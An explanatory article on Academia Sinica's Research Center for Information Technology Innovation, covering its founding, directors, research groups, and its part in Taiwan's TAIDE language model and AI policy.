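# Academia Sinica's Research Center for Information Technology Innovation (CITI)

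## Why did Academia Sinica create CITI beside its Institute of Information Science?

The Research Center for Information Technology Innovation (CITI) is a computing research center in Taipei. It belongs to Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, and opened in February 2007. Academia Sinica already had a computer science institute, the Institute of Information Science (IIS), which dates from 1982 and proposed the new center. In its first years, CITI took over a group of large, application-heavy projects from IIS, including a national program to digitize Taiwan's cultural and natural history collections. Its researchers are now grouped into thematic centers for information security, for intelligent and ubiquitous computing, and for AI.

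Academia Sinica was founded in 1928 and does its research in its own units. It says in a recruitment notice that it has 24 institutes and nine research centers, with more than 8,000 staff. The 2014 version of the Organization Act of Academia Sinica (1928) attaches the academy to the Office of the President and makes it responsible for doing research across the sciences and humanities, guiding and rewarding academic research, and training researchers. A Council decides the academy's structure and must approve any new institute or center. Its members are the academy's president, vice presidents and unit directors, along with 30 to 50 people elected by the academicians.

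An institute and a research center differ in purpose. Under Academia Sinica's (2002) regulations for its centers, a center brings together researchers from the institutes, or outside experts, for interdisciplinary research, a specific project or a service. Before founding one, the academy has to consider whether its existing units are insufficient for the work. It also has to estimate how long it will need each thematic center, and staff who finish a center's task return to their home unit or move to another. Founding a center also takes fewer steps. Under Academia Sinica's (1990) institute regulations, an institute starts as a preparatory office and needs a second approval from the Council, while a center needs only one.

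The minutes of Academia Sinica's April 2007 Council meeting, *中央研究院第 19 屆評議會第 4 次會議紀錄*, state that institutes are for basic science and research centers are for interdisciplinary research. They list seven centers founded on that principle since January 2003, in fields from genomics to the humanities, with CITI the most recent. New centers were therefore not unusual by 2007, but CITI came out of an existing institute in its own field. That institute continued to operate, so the academy had to distinguish between two computing units.

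### From a project inside IIS to a separate center

In early 2003 IIS reviewed its information and communications work, much of it commissioned by outside bodies such as the National Science Council, then the government's research funder. On 21 April 2003 it briefed the academy's president and vice presidents on a plan for an "Infocomm Center" within the institute. They agreed, and in January 2004 IIS began running the center as a two-year project. This history comes from IIS's own proposal for CITI, as recorded in the minutes of Academia Sinica's Council meeting of 14 October 2006, *中央研究院第 19 屆評議會第 3 次會議紀錄*.

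Leaving the institute took longer. The academy's leadership and the units concerned met for two years before they had a plan, which called for five thematic centers and several research projects. A successful thematic center might later become a separate research center. The academy's General Assembly, which handles general affairs, passed the plan on 16 March 2006, but the Council sent it back for revision on 15 April. The plan returned in October under the name "Innovative Information Technology Research Center", and the Council approved it by a majority show of hands as the Research Center for Information Technology Innovation. The minutes don't record a reason for the revision or the change of name.

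Institute of Information Science, Academia Sinica's *本所提議成立的資訊科技創新研究中心 (Research Center for Information Technology Innovation)已於2006年10月14日獲得評議會核可通過* reports that the academy's council approved IIS's proposal for the center on October 14, 2006. CITI would be the third research center in the Division of Mathematics and Physical Sciences, after those for applied sciences and environmental changes. Every project then running in the Infocomm Center would move into it.

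CITI therefore had projects before it had a director. The academy advertised the post in early 2007 in Academia Sinica E-news' *Announcement for the Director Search*, offering a three-year term with the possibility of a second. The computer scientist Chung Laung Liu chaired the search committee. IIS advertised for a new director in the same issue. According to Academia Sinica's April minutes, D. T. Lee of IIS, the institute CITI had just left, became CITI's acting director on 7 March 2007.

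### Specialists, integration and advice to government

In its director's message of May 2010, the Institute of Information Science (IIS) later explained the split by the kind of people the work needed. IIS wrote that it had always focused on "fundamental and long-term research", but many of its projects had grown into software with large communities of users and needed a different sort of specialist to maintain the software and deal with the users. The Chinese text of *Director's Message* in the printed brochure says more directly that the experimental platforms need professionals who are not researchers to look after them, so that there is still support once the platforms open to the public.

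In research institutes, someone who keeps a system online for years, answers its users and fixes its faults usually has much less to show a promotion committee than a researcher who invents a method and publishes it. Many IIS staff were not research fellows. Even in 2010, after the transfers to CITI, IIS had slightly more than 300 research associates and specialists, compared with 38 fellows and about 30 postdoctoral researchers.

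In the 2006 proposal, IIS argued that a separate center would have more suitable rules for hiring, promoting and assessing technical and service staff, who could then build careers and pass on their skills. It is unclear how much the move could change for them, since the academy's current regulations allow institutes and centers nearly the same technical posts, from system analysts to assistant technicians, and let both employ research specialists. If technical staff did benefit, it was probably from a change in who judged their work and by what standard, because a center can include service among its purposes, while IIS defined itself by fundamental research.

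In its profile at Academia Sinica, CITI says it was created to integrate information technology research and development across the academy's organizations and to support interdisciplinary work that uses information technology. It doesn't mention maintaining software. This account is compatible with IIS's, and both go back to the 2006 proposal. The proposal first describes how CITI would bring together the development, application and service work then under way at IIS, the academy's Computing Center and other units. The argument about careers for technical staff comes a sentence later. IIS later stressed the staffing problem that CITI had solved for it, while CITI stressed integration because that gave it a purpose of its own.

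IIS's version fits the early record better than the other. The projects that can be traced into CITI came from IIS, and CITI did not absorb the Computing Center. The academy still has a separate Department of Information Technology Services, so CITI did not bring all of the academy's computing into one unit. The department's director is an IIS research fellow, according to a speaker profile on the conference site Sched.

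The proposal also gave a reason that neither later account mentions. IIS wanted the new center to take a more active part in advising the government, which Academia Sinica had been doing on free software policy, telemedicine and a white paper about national information security. The April 2007 minutes kept this advisory role among CITI's founding tasks, along with promoting the use of new information technology, providing expert consultation, and helping to train people who could work across fields such as bioinformatics, digital archives and geographic information systems.

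The advertisement for a director, by contrast, emphasized research. It called for a "recognized intellectual leader" with a distinguished scholarly record, who would recruit outstanding faculty and start new lines of research, and it promised the center its own full-time research fellows. It mentioned services only as a topic, "information technology enabled services". A director who followed this brief would effectively build a second research institute, regardless of IIS's plans for its application software.

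### The projects that moved

The 2010 message from IIS lists the work it handed over. The largest items were the National Digital Archives Program, a program for grid and scientific computing, and the Taiwan Information Security Program. Grid computing links machines at many sites into a shared pool for heavy calculation, and the users of this program were physicists. The security program trained and recruited specialists in information security, and CITI still has a thematic center in that field. IIS also passed on its work on free and open-source software, some of its bioinformatics work, and a project called Sensor Information Systems for Active Retirees and Assisted Living (SISARL).

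Most of these serve people outside computer science: physicists, curators, biologists, and older people living at home. That fits both the regulations' idea of a center and IIS's complaint about large user communities. It also meant that CITI inherited work as varied as a physics grid and sensors for retirees, which had little in common except that neither was fundamental computer science.

The digital archives are the best example of how the division of labor worked in practice. The National Digital Archives Program, a ten-year project funded by several government agencies, covered maps, pictures, documents, sound and video from academic, government and private collections. Academia Sinica started on its share in 2002. This included Taiwan's fish and mollusks, Ming and Qing documents, old contracts, rubbings from stone and bronze, and aboriginal artifacts, according to *Academia Sinica Digital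 Archives Projects* from the Taiwan e-Learning and Digital Archives Program (TELDAP), the national program that followed from 2008 to 2012.

IIS had become involved in digital archiving through research. One of its groups found ways to restore old photographs and films of very poor quality, and the archives program used the techniques on large numbers of images. But most of what a national archive needs is more routine. The 2007 annual report of the National Digital Archives Program (NDAP) lists the jobs shared across institutions: a union catalog, a public display system, off-site backup, common standards and a platform for technical support. These have to keep working after the research ends, and IIS said it lacked the right staff for such jobs. The program also produced research, with 228 academic papers that year, 169 of them at conferences, according to the same report.

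The archives went to CITI in 2007, where a digital archives division carried out TELDAP. The program ended in 2012, and the division closed on 31 January 2013. The Academia Sinica Center for Digital Cultures opened the next day to continue the work. It maintains and extends the archives, runs an online Open Museum and a research platform for the digital humanities, and describes itself as "product- and praxis-oriented". The Institute of History and Philology, a humanities unit, conducts the center's main project and was still doing so in 2024, according to the list in the center's *Past Projects*.

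Under the regulations for research centers, when a thematic center's expected time runs out, an advisory committee considers whether the academy still needs it, and the academy can pass its projects to another unit and dissolve it. The archives may have gone to historians because a humanities institute was better placed to direct the work that remained. By 2013 the big national push to digitize was over, and that work was largely looking after collections and finding scholarly uses for them. The move left CITI, after six years, without the project that best matched IIS's reason for creating it.

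### Where the line blurred

IIS took part in service as well as research, even for the archives, so the two units were never strictly divided into research at IIS and service at CITI. While CITI's division ran the TELDAP program, the program's project for research and development in archive technology drew its members from IIS and the Computing Center. They did "pioneering research", but they also provided consulting and technical services, set up procedures for metadata (the descriptive records that make an archive searchable) and wrote software tools. Keh-Jiann Chen of IIS is listed as principal investigator of another TELDAP project. Its co-investigators included Da-Wei Wang, who was then both a researcher at IIS and director of the Computing Center.

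IIS also kept working on applications. Its *Director's Message* (2012) spends several paragraphs on products before repeating the explanation for CITI almost word for word. More than a million people in Taiwan had used IIS's intelligent Chinese input system. Its researchers had built a device that counted how many people watched the advertisements on a video wall, and a system for reading blurred license plates. They had passed their analysis of online game traffic to the company Gamania, which used it to combat network lag and cheating. Taiwan's disease control agency had been using an IIS simulation since 2010 to prepare for pandemic influenza. By the reasoning given for CITI in 2007, much of this work belonged there. IIS seems to have moved the projects that had become programs, with national budgets and standing staff, and kept the applications that its researchers could still run as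 research.

The overlap is more obvious in AI. In 2012 IIS was already combining pattern matching with machine learning in its tools for Chinese. The IIS fellow profiled on Sched works on the internet of things and AI analysis of sensor data, with more than 20,000 air-quality sensors in 59 countries. CITI covers nearly the same areas with two thematic centers, one for AI and another for intelligent and ubiquitous computing.

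The two units also share people. According to the Chinese text of the 2010 IIS brochure, many IIS researchers held joint appointments at CITI to encourage closer cooperation. Academia Sinica's *中央研究院研究人員合聘及借調作業要點* (2007) set the terms for joint appointments in the year CITI opened. An appointment lasts three years and is renewable. The researcher normally keeps an office in the home unit, which also decides on promotion and does the annual review; the second unit only supplies evidence of the person's work there. Joint appointees may attend the second unit's meetings but as a rule do not vote on its staff or budget. An IIS fellow could therefore spend much of the week on a CITI project and still be evaluated by IIS. This weakens the argument that a separate center would give applied work its own standard, at least for the fellows. The technical staff covered by the 2006 proposal were in a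 different position because they could move to CITI outright.

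## Who has led CITI, and what do its research groups study?

CITI has had five heads since 2007. The first, D. T. Lee, was acting director from March 2007 and also became acting director of IIS on 1 July. He was to stay at IIS until it had a new director. That took until 15 September 2008, when Academia Sinica's *Personnel* column announced Pen-Chung Yew as director of IIS and Ming-Syan Chen as director of CITI. Lee therefore seems to have led both units for the first 14 months of the new division of labor. Academia Sinica described him as a fellow of CITI in March 2007 and as a fellow of IIS in July.

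| Head of CITI | Period | Research field |
|---|---|---|
| D. T. Lee (acting) | 7 March 2007 to September 2008 | Computational geometry |
| Ming-Syan Chen | 15 September 2008 to January 2015 | Databases, data mining, social networks, multimedia networking |
| Tei-Wei Kuo | 20 January 2015 to July 2016 | Real-time and embedded systems, non-volatile memory |
| Yennun Huang | 1 August 2016 to 1 March 2024 (acting until 9 October 2017 and again from 9 October 2023) | Dependable computing, fault tolerance, security |
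| Ai-Chun Pang | Since 1 March 2024 | Wireless and mobile networks, edge computing |

Chen had just spent a year as president of the Institute for Information Industry, one of Taiwan's largest information technology organizations. According to his biography at National Taiwan University, he had worked at IBM's research laboratory in New York State from 1988 to 1996 and won a company award for his part in a major database product. His main subject is data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. Academia Sinica gave him a second three-year term in 2011. When it ended in September 2014, he had no successor, so Academia Sinica kept him on until one took office.

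Kuo worked on flash memory and on computers that have to respond by a deadline, such as the controller in a car's brakes. Academia Sinica dates his directorship from 20 January 2015, but in June of that year it announced an appointment running from 1 February 2016 to 19 January 2018. The end date falls exactly three years after he started, so the notice probably reflects a change in the terms of his employment partway through a normal term. He left early, staying at CITI until July 2016 and becoming executive vice president of National Taiwan University in August, according to IEEE CEDA's *Tei-Wei Kuo*, a profile from the electronic design council of the engineering society IEEE.

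Huang led the center longer than anyone else, for seven years and seven months. He won awards at Bell Labs in the 1990s for software fault tolerance, which means keeping a program running when part of it fails. He was already a fellow at CITI when he took over. Academia Sinica's announcement of his successor, *本院資訊科技創新研究中心主任自113年3月1日起由特聘研究員逄愛君女士接任* (2024), lists him as full director for exactly six years. That matches the two three-year terms in the 2007 job advertisement and would explain why he was acting director again for his last five months.

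Pang came from National Taiwan University, where she had been a professor and associate dean, and had also co-founded the company OmniEyes. She was still director in September 2026. Her current research includes edge intelligence, which runs AI on or near the device that collects the data, and semantic communications, in which a transmitter sends only the information the receiver needs for its task. According to Academia Sinica, her two deputies, Chih-Yu Wang and Ronald Y. Chang, also list wireless communications first among their fields. CITI's three leaders are thus all network researchers, although the center began with archives, a physics grid and security.

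### Fifteen posts and a larger staff

In February 2024 CITI had 15 people in established research and research-technical posts. That is small for a unit with three thematic centers, and less than half the number of research fellows IIS had in 2010. At that size, a few departures matter. In May 2024 two CITI fellows, Huang and Yuh-Jye Lee, went on loan to government posts, according to Academia Sinica's *Personnel* (2024) column.

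The number leaves out most of the people who work at CITI. Joint fellows have limited voting rights, but one of them, Chun-Shien Lu, was head of the security center in November 2025. CITI also has adjunct fellows on fixed terms; Academia Sinica's *Personnel* (2020) column announced one 16-month appointment. Below them are postdoctoral researchers, visiting scholars, assistants and conscripts who do research in place of ordinary military service.

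Doctoral students are the other large addition. Academia Sinica lists three programs at CITI. One is in data science. The other two belong to the Taiwan International Graduate Program, which the academy runs with universities and teaches in English. One of these covers social networks and human-centered computing, and the other covers AIoT, the combination of machine learning with networked sensors and devices. The universities award the degrees, but students can do their research in an academy laboratory under one of its fellows, so a fellow with no teaching department can still build up a group. When CITI congratulated Chuan-Ju Wang's laboratory on its results at TREC iKAT 2025, an international contest for conversational question-answering systems, it named seven lab members, almost half the number of established posts in the whole center.

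### Information security and TWISC

The Taiwan Information Security Center (TWISC) was founded on 1 April 2006, ten months before CITI opened, according to TWISC@NCHU, its branch at National Chung Hsing University. Its purpose was to pool the resources of universities and research institutes for work on national information security. After the security program moved to CITI, TWISC became the English name of a thematic center there, whose Chinese name translates as the Information and Communications Security Thematic Center.

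The name TWISC covers both a research group inside CITI and a network that reaches into universities. The Chung Hsing branch has its own director and heads for software security, hardware security and cooperation with industry. Since January 2015 it has taken part in projects funded by what was then the Ministry of Science and Technology. It first worked on smart electricity meters, renewable energy equipment and intrusion detection for critical infrastructure. One of its current topics is the physical unclonable function, a circuit that uses tiny manufacturing differences to give each chip its own identifier. The branch calls itself a sub-center of TWISC and doesn't mention CITI. This suggests that the university runs it under the shared name and purpose, so its research shouldn't be counted as CITI's.

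The group inside CITI is small. In November 2025 Academia Sinica listed Lu and five others:

- Lu studies security and privacy in multimedia and sensor networks.
- Huang studies dependable computing.
- Yuh-Jye Lee applies machine learning and data mining to security.
- Meng Chang Chen works on network and system security.
- Tung Chou designs, attacks and implements post-quantum ciphers, which are meant to survive an attack by a quantum computer.
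- A research technician, 李政池, works on encrypted messaging.

By September 2026 Huang had replaced Lu as head.

Much of this work produces software or hardware. Academia Sinica's *II-A-2-4. 物聯網/資通安全*, a list of the academy's inventions in security and the internet of things, includes a 2021 system by Chen and a colleague that analyzes malicious behavior using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. The list also includes an encrypted instant messenger called SKI+, which D. T. Lee, the former acting director, and colleagues disclosed in 2019, and an end-to-end secure messaging service intended to resist quantum computers, which the group's technician disclosed in November 2024.

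Chou's entry on the list is a hardware key generator for the Classic McEliece cipher, disclosed in February 2022 with Ruben Niederhagen, Po-Jen Chen, Jakub Szefer and Wen Wang. Common public-key ciphers such as RSA rely on problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly. Classic McEliece, whose original version Robert McEliece proposed in 1978, relies instead on the difficulty of correcting errors in a message without knowing the secret structure of the error-correcting code. The main drawback of Classic McEliece is its large public key, which is also slow to generate.

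To generate a key with the cipher's smallest standard settings, the device picks a secret polynomial of degree 64 and a secret ordering of 3,488 elements from a finite field of 4,096, which together define the code. It evaluates the polynomial at each element and uses the results to fill a table of bits with 768 rows and 3,488 columns. Then it adds rows to one another until the first 768 columns have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The remaining 2,720 columns are the public key, which takes up 261,120 bytes, about a thousand times as much as the 256-byte modulus of a standard 2,048-bit RSA key.

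The row operations can also fail. If the first 768 columns are not independent, adding rows cannot produce the diagonal, and the device has to start again with new secrets. A random square table of bits has independent columns only about 29% of the time, so generating a key takes three or four attempts on average.

Chou and colleagues implemented the procedure on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. The procedure adds rows of bits, which is simple but must be done a great many times. An ordinary processor handles a row in pieces, whereas a custom circuit can work on many more bits at once. The resulting circuit generates keys directly, which is useful for equipment that has to make its own keys and can't rely on a powerful server to do it.

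### Artificial intelligence of things

In its English profile of CITI, Academia Sinica calls the second thematic center the Intelligent & Ubiquitous Computing Center, but the center's Chinese name means "intelligent internet of things", or AIoT. It is unclear whether the center was renamed. The English name may be outdated, since "ubiquitous computing" is a term from around 1990 for computers built into everyday surroundings, or it may just be a loose translation. The security center's English and Chinese names don't match either.

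CITI's stated strategy is to start from theory and aim at practical use. According to Academia Sinica, the center wants to work with companies, spread the technology it develops, improve people's quality of life and be visible at leading conferences. Its head, Shie-Yuan Wang, works in fields including programmable network switches, satellite networks and wearable medical devices. The deputy director, Chih-Yu Wang, works on wireless networks, game theory and the economics of networks. The center displays recent papers by these two researchers.

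Those papers are less related to everyday devices than the strategy would suggest. Of the four on display, two are about machine learning on graphs, one quantum networks and one monitoring internet traffic. The traffic monitoring paper, by Shie-Yuan Wang and T. C. Lin, is the closest to something an operator could install.

Network operators need to know who is sending what to whom. NetFlow and its successor IPFIX, the standard ways of recording this, group packets with the same sender, receiver and type of traffic into flows and keep a count for each flow. Fast links carry too many packets to count, so routers often sample them, perhaps one in a thousand. Long downloads still show up at that rate, but a flow of ten packets has about a 99% chance (0.999^10) of being missed. This is a problem for security because an attacker who probes thousands of machines may send only a packet or two to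 each.

Wang and Lin built their monitoring system on a hardware switch programmable in P4, a language for specifying how a switch processes each packet. This lets the switch count at the speed of the traffic. But such a switch has little memory and allows only a few simple steps per packet, so a precise monitor must use very little of either. Wang and Lin measured the system's performance on real hardware.

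The two graph papers share four authors, including Chih-Yu Wang and Che Lin. Both concern heterogeneous information networks, which are graphs with more than one kind of node and link. A graph about films, for example, might contain films, actors and studios. Its builder can treat genre as an attribute, which is a label attached to each film, or as an entity, which is a separate node linked to every film of that genre. If genre is an entity, a learning system can pass information from one comedy to another through the comedy node. The choice is often made out of habit, but it changes what the system can learn. "Atomic HINs", a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, is about this "entity-attribute duality". The companion paper, "HINPool", is about classifying whole graphs instead of single nodes.

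The quantum paper addresses a scheduling problem. A quantum network connects distant users by creating entangled pairs of particles between neighboring stations, then joining these short links into a long one (swapping). Stored pairs lose quality over time (decoherence), so a link may decay if it is created too long before its neighbor is ready, but waiting too long to create it delays the whole route. Chih-Yu Wang and four colleagues optimize when to create the links and in what order to join them, accounting for this decay.

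### The Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center

The third center is meant to bring together CITI's AI resources and be its point of contact with industry. Academia Sinica says the center will focus on applications and services, train researchers, work with other disciplines, and study how AI will affect society, the economy and industry. The recent papers it displays are all technical and do not yet address those effects.

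Yu Tsao heads the center. He studies speech, particularly technology for people who have trouble hearing or speaking. He works on speech enhancement, which removes noise from a recording; voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's; and signals from the body. Yun-Hsuan Lien joined in July 2025.

Chuan-Ju Wang's recent work ranges from finance to statistics. With four colleagues she presented a method for identifying financial risk relations at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Companies can share a risk without trading with each other, for instance because both depend on the same raw material, and an investor who holds shares in both is less diversified than it seems. Another of her papers, with Cheng-Der Fuh and others, is about measuring how far apart two statistical models are. The measure is the Rényi divergence, which for two distributions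 p and q is

D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α).

It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ, and the number α sets how much weight goes to outcomes that are much more likely under p than under q. For independent observations, the total is the sum of the values for each observation. The paper studies hidden Markov models, which are often used for speech and in which each observation depends on an unseen state that changes over time. These observations are not independent, so the simple sum doesn't work.

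Chiu-Han Hsiao's work is closer to the center's promise to help industry. He and six colleagues studied moth orchids, which can grow one or two flower spikes. Plants with two usually sell for more, so growers want to predict how many spikes a plant will have. A small nursery has few records to train a model on and may not want to show them to competitors.

Their answer is federated learning. Each nursery trains a copy of the same model on its own records and shares only the model's adjusted settings. Usually, a central server averages these settings, giving more weight to nurseries with more records, and returns the result for another round. After enough rounds, every nursery has a model trained on all the nurseries' records, without any of them handing over its own.

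A nursery with a lot of data gives more to the shared model than it gets back, so it might do better commercially to stay out. Hsiao and Yeong-Sung Lin, one of the orchid paper's authors, had already disclosed an invention in March 2024 that addresses this problem, a general federated learning algorithm with a mechanism for dividing the profits fairly among the participants.

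## How did CITI move toward AI, and what part does it play in Taiwan's AI policy?

CITI's move toward AI has no clear starting date, because Academia Sinica gives no founding date for the AI thematic center and some of CITI's security researchers already worked on machine learning. One of them, Yuh-Jye Lee, ran the security center from 2018 to February 2021, according to the biography accompanying his speech *主權AI與韌性國家* ("Sovereign AI and the Resilient Nation").

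The signs of CITI's move toward AI are clearer from September 2023, when Yennun Huang, then its director, gave a public talk on SinicaWisdom, a service Academia Sinica was developing to help with its administrative work. The service used a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Huang gave the talk with Lun-Wei Ku of IIS, so CITI was probably not working on the service alone.

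Language models tend to give a wrong answer when they lack the right one. Huang (2023) pointed out in *Academia Sinica Service LLM Wisdom* that the usual way of applying them to an organization's own documents makes this worse. A search system first finds documents that look relevant, and the model answers from those. This stops the model from answering a question about the academy's leave policy with another employer's rules, but leaves it with less information to work from. If the search misses the right document, the model may still write a confident answer, which someone has to check.

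SinicaWisdom was meant to "acknowledge what it does not know" and offer other useful information instead of simply refusing. Huang's abstract includes no test results. A fair test would measure both how often the system answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it could have answered, because a system can keep the first rate low by refusing almost everything.

Academia Sinica began to organize its AI work in 2024. Focus Taiwan reported on 1 July that the academy had opened an AI promotion office, which would focus on uses in the humanities. CITI's main contribution is the AI Cooperative, which helps researchers in any field apply AI to their data. Academia Sinica's *What is the “AI Cooperative”?* lists Yu Tsao, then a deputy director of CITI, as the cooperative's head, and its other specialists come from IIS and the Institute of Statistical Science. Researchers can book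 a consultation at CITI on Thursday afternoons, according to Academia Sinica's *AI 合作社是什麼?*, and there have been workshops on AI for history and for biological images. This is close to the consulting role the academy gave CITI at its founding.

The academy also started funding AI projects across its institutes. It called for proposals in July 2024 and began funding two-year projects in January 2025, according to Academia Sinica's *Innovative AI Applications in Humanities and Scientific Research (I-AI-A) Projects*. Academia Sinica lists three of these grants among CITI's news, one under each thematic center. In the security center, Chun-Shien Lu and Jun-Cheng Chen are working on AI-generated images. In the AIoT center, Chen and Chih-Yu Wang are studying how to train models on data that other models generated. In the AI center, Chuan-Ju Wang is working on large language models in industry.

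There is much less evidence that CITI has moved into research on digital society. The AI center has yet to display papers on the social and economic effects it plans to study. The three grants are technical too, although the program also covers the humanities and social sciences. The Cooperative's 2024 lectures included one on social science and another on the European Union's AI Act, but these were talks for colleagues. The public's reaction to TAIDE, the government's own language model, would have been an obvious subject for CITI, but Jao (2024), a master's student at National Chengchi University, studied it instead. *The development of the 'Taiwanese ChatGPT'* used sentiment analysis and a theory of how innovations spread.

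### Yuh-Jye Lee and the start of TAIDE

The Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) is a family of language models adapted for Taiwan. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which funds research for the government, announced the project in February 2023 and launched it on 27 April. According to his biography, Lee initiated the project, but he was not yet a CITI fellow. He had been deputy head of the NSTC's science and technology policy office for two years, until January 2023, and had worked there on national policy and research budgets. In June 2023 the Taipei Times described him as a professor of applied mathematics at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. He became a research fellow at CITI in August, after the TAIDE team had already shown its first model.

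Lee remained chief convener of TAIDE into 2024, so a CITI fellow led it for some months. But the work was spread over many organizations. The National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), in *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), credits a government policy research center with collecting and screening the training text. NCHC supplied the computing, and professors from several universities took part. The team list accompanying TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* places Lee and Chiu-Han Hsiao, also of CITI, under "early participation". It names Hen-Hsen Huang of IIS as the Academia Sinica researcher building the models.

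Taiwan News put TAIDE's budget at NT$230 million (US$7.4 million), while the Taipei Times gave a figure about ten times higher, NT$2 billion to NT$3 billion. The lower figure is probably correct. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, and a translator could have mistaken that unit for a billion.

### How the team adapted Llama

The TAIDE team started from Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta lets others download and modify. The team says its first demonstration, on 14 June 2023, used Llama 2. Meta didn't release Llama 2 until July, so the demonstration probably used the original Llama.

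The team first enlarged the model's vocabulary. A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, characters or fragments. Llama 2 has tokens for relatively few Chinese characters and splits the others into bytes, usually three for each character, so Chinese text takes more tokens and more time to process. The team added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words, according to National Taiwan University's *TAIDE*. Because the model had not yet learned how the new tokens are used, the team trained it further on Traditional Chinese text to predict each next token. The team then trained it for conversation and five office tasks: writing articles, writing letters, summarizing, translating English into Chinese, and translating Chinese into English.

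For the Llama 3 version, the extra training covered 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and took 2,336 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The team finished in four days, which would have required at least 24 chips running continuously. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 350 times as much, so Meta had still chosen most of the data the model learned from.

TAIDE lists five public releases up to February 2026:

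| Date | Model | Starting model | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-7B | Llama 2 | First public release, open to commercial use |
| 29 April 2024 | Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 | Llama 3 | Preview on a newer base |
| 11 February 2025 | Llama3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | Llama 3.1 | Handles 131,000 tokens at once, up from 8,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat | Google's Gemma 3 | Better at office tasks and longer conversations |
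| 13 February 2026 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 | Google's Gemma 3 | More training on Taiwanese material; wording closer to local usage |

TAIDE also had a 13-billion-parameter model for academic research in 2024. More than 6,000 people downloaded TAIDE-LX-7B in its first two weeks, and total downloads had passed 170,000 by 2025, according to *Taiwan's version of ChatGPT "TAIDE" downloaded over 170,000 times*. In the same article, NCHC deputy director Yao Chin-min said the team could not retrain for every new version of Llama.

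### The chatbot that answered as if from China

In October 2023, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, another model from Academia Sinica, gave the kind of answers that TAIDE was meant to avoid. It was built by the CKIP Lab, which IIS and the Institute of Linguistics formed in 1986 to study Chinese language processing. When asked who led "our country", the model named Xi Jinping, and it gave China's national day, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October, according to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024). *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reported that the trial version soon disappeared from the lab's website.

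Lee, by then a CITI fellow, publicly explained the chatbot's failure, though CITI had not built it. *China data slowing Taiwan's AI efforts* (Ou and Chin, 2023) reports that he said the model had picked up web content from China through Llama 2. He thought Taiwan needed its own language model. Finding the text for one would be hard, since much of what Taiwanese people post on social media is gibberish, short-lived slang or arguments.

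The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates other agencies, gave a slightly different cause in its 2025 report, which says that the test model had used Chinese training datasets. The difference matters for TAIDE, which also used Llama 2. If the fault came from the text that the CKIP group added, the TAIDE team could avoid it by choosing other text, but if it came from Llama 2 itself, the team had to correct it through further training. The added text and Llama 2 may both have contributed.

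Eric Huang of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association told Ou and Chin that some Taiwanese developers convert text from China's simplified characters to traditional ones. But "our country" in an article from Beijing still means China after the conversion. Developers can also leave out material from China, though Huang warned that a model with too little data may produce more made-up answers.

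### Finding text that TAIDE could use

The TAIDE team asked the owners of Traditional Chinese texts for permission one at a time. The Control Yuan counted 58 collections obtained this way from the public sector, only two of which were available in full on the government's open data site. Most open data consists of statistics and lists, which are of little use for teaching a model to write. The digital ministry offered the team about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023. The team used none of them, and the ministry didn't know what had happened to its offer.

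Text on government websites was not much easier to use. Many agencies had hired contractors who kept the copyright, or had set conditions on reuse. Of 186 sites the ministry checked, four had waived copyright entirely. The Central News Agency, which the Control Yuan counts as part of the public sector, asked TAIDE for payment, while the private news site ETtoday was willing to provide its text for free.

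The Control Yuan also warned that TAIDE was losing staff. The number of full-time engineers fell from six in the project's first phase to two in its second, and the number of part-time researchers fell from 32 to 22. The government has continued to promote the model. In 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs included it among 32 language models that agencies can try before they buy, alongside ChatGPT and Gemini. In June NCHC began taking applications from companies and teams that want help building on TAIDE, according to CNA's *國研院國網中心推AI賦能方案與工作坊 助創新應用推進* (2026).

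### What "trustworthy" means

For TAIDE, "trustworthy" mostly refers to where its training text comes from and how well the model covers Taiwan. National Taiwan University lists legally obtained data and an emphasis on Taiwanese culture among the model's features, and NCHC says it can also prevent inappropriate responses. By November 2024, the NSTC had compared the 8-billion-parameter TAIDE with Meta's models on the five office tasks. According to the Control Yuan, the NSTC found that TAIDE's performance was close to that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and well ahead of Llama 3 of the same size.

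These are reasonable aims for a model that writes letters for government offices. But the promise of licensed data can only apply to the text that the team added, because nobody at TAIDE chose or licensed what Meta and Google used. The listed features also don't include admitting ignorance, which was the purpose of SinicaWisdom, or resisting users who try to trick the model into harmful answers.

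Lee makes a broader political case in his speech, arguing that if everyone in Taiwan used AI from China, China could gradually gain control over how people think, and that TAIDE would let Taiwan take charge of its own AI. Chang Chau-lyan, NCHC's director, divides such "sovereign AI" into control over data, computing power and models, according to Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026). TAIDE's control is strongest over data, since its team selects local text, but it still depends on American companies for the models it starts from.

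### Research on AI safety at CITI

On 25 January 2024 CITI hosted a forum on TAIDE and AI safety, which Academia Sinica lists among the security center's events. Lee was running that center for a second time, from August 2023 to February 2024, which probably explains why a forum on a national language model took place there. The Chinese word 安全 in the forum's title means both safety and security, so the title could refer to protecting people from a model or protecting the model from attackers.

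Lu and Chen's grant is more clearly for AI safety research. They are working on two defenses against faked images, detectors and watermarks. A detector looks for traces left by an image generator. It works without the developer's cooperation, but it may miss images from a generator unlike those it was trained on. A watermark is a signal that the generator hides in an image when making it. Checking for a known signal is easier, but developers have to agree to add it, and someone may edit the image to remove it. The two methods are useful together because a person who wants to deceive will prefer a generator that doesn't add watermarks, and a detector may still catch those images. The project is due to run until the end of 2026.

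### From CITI into government

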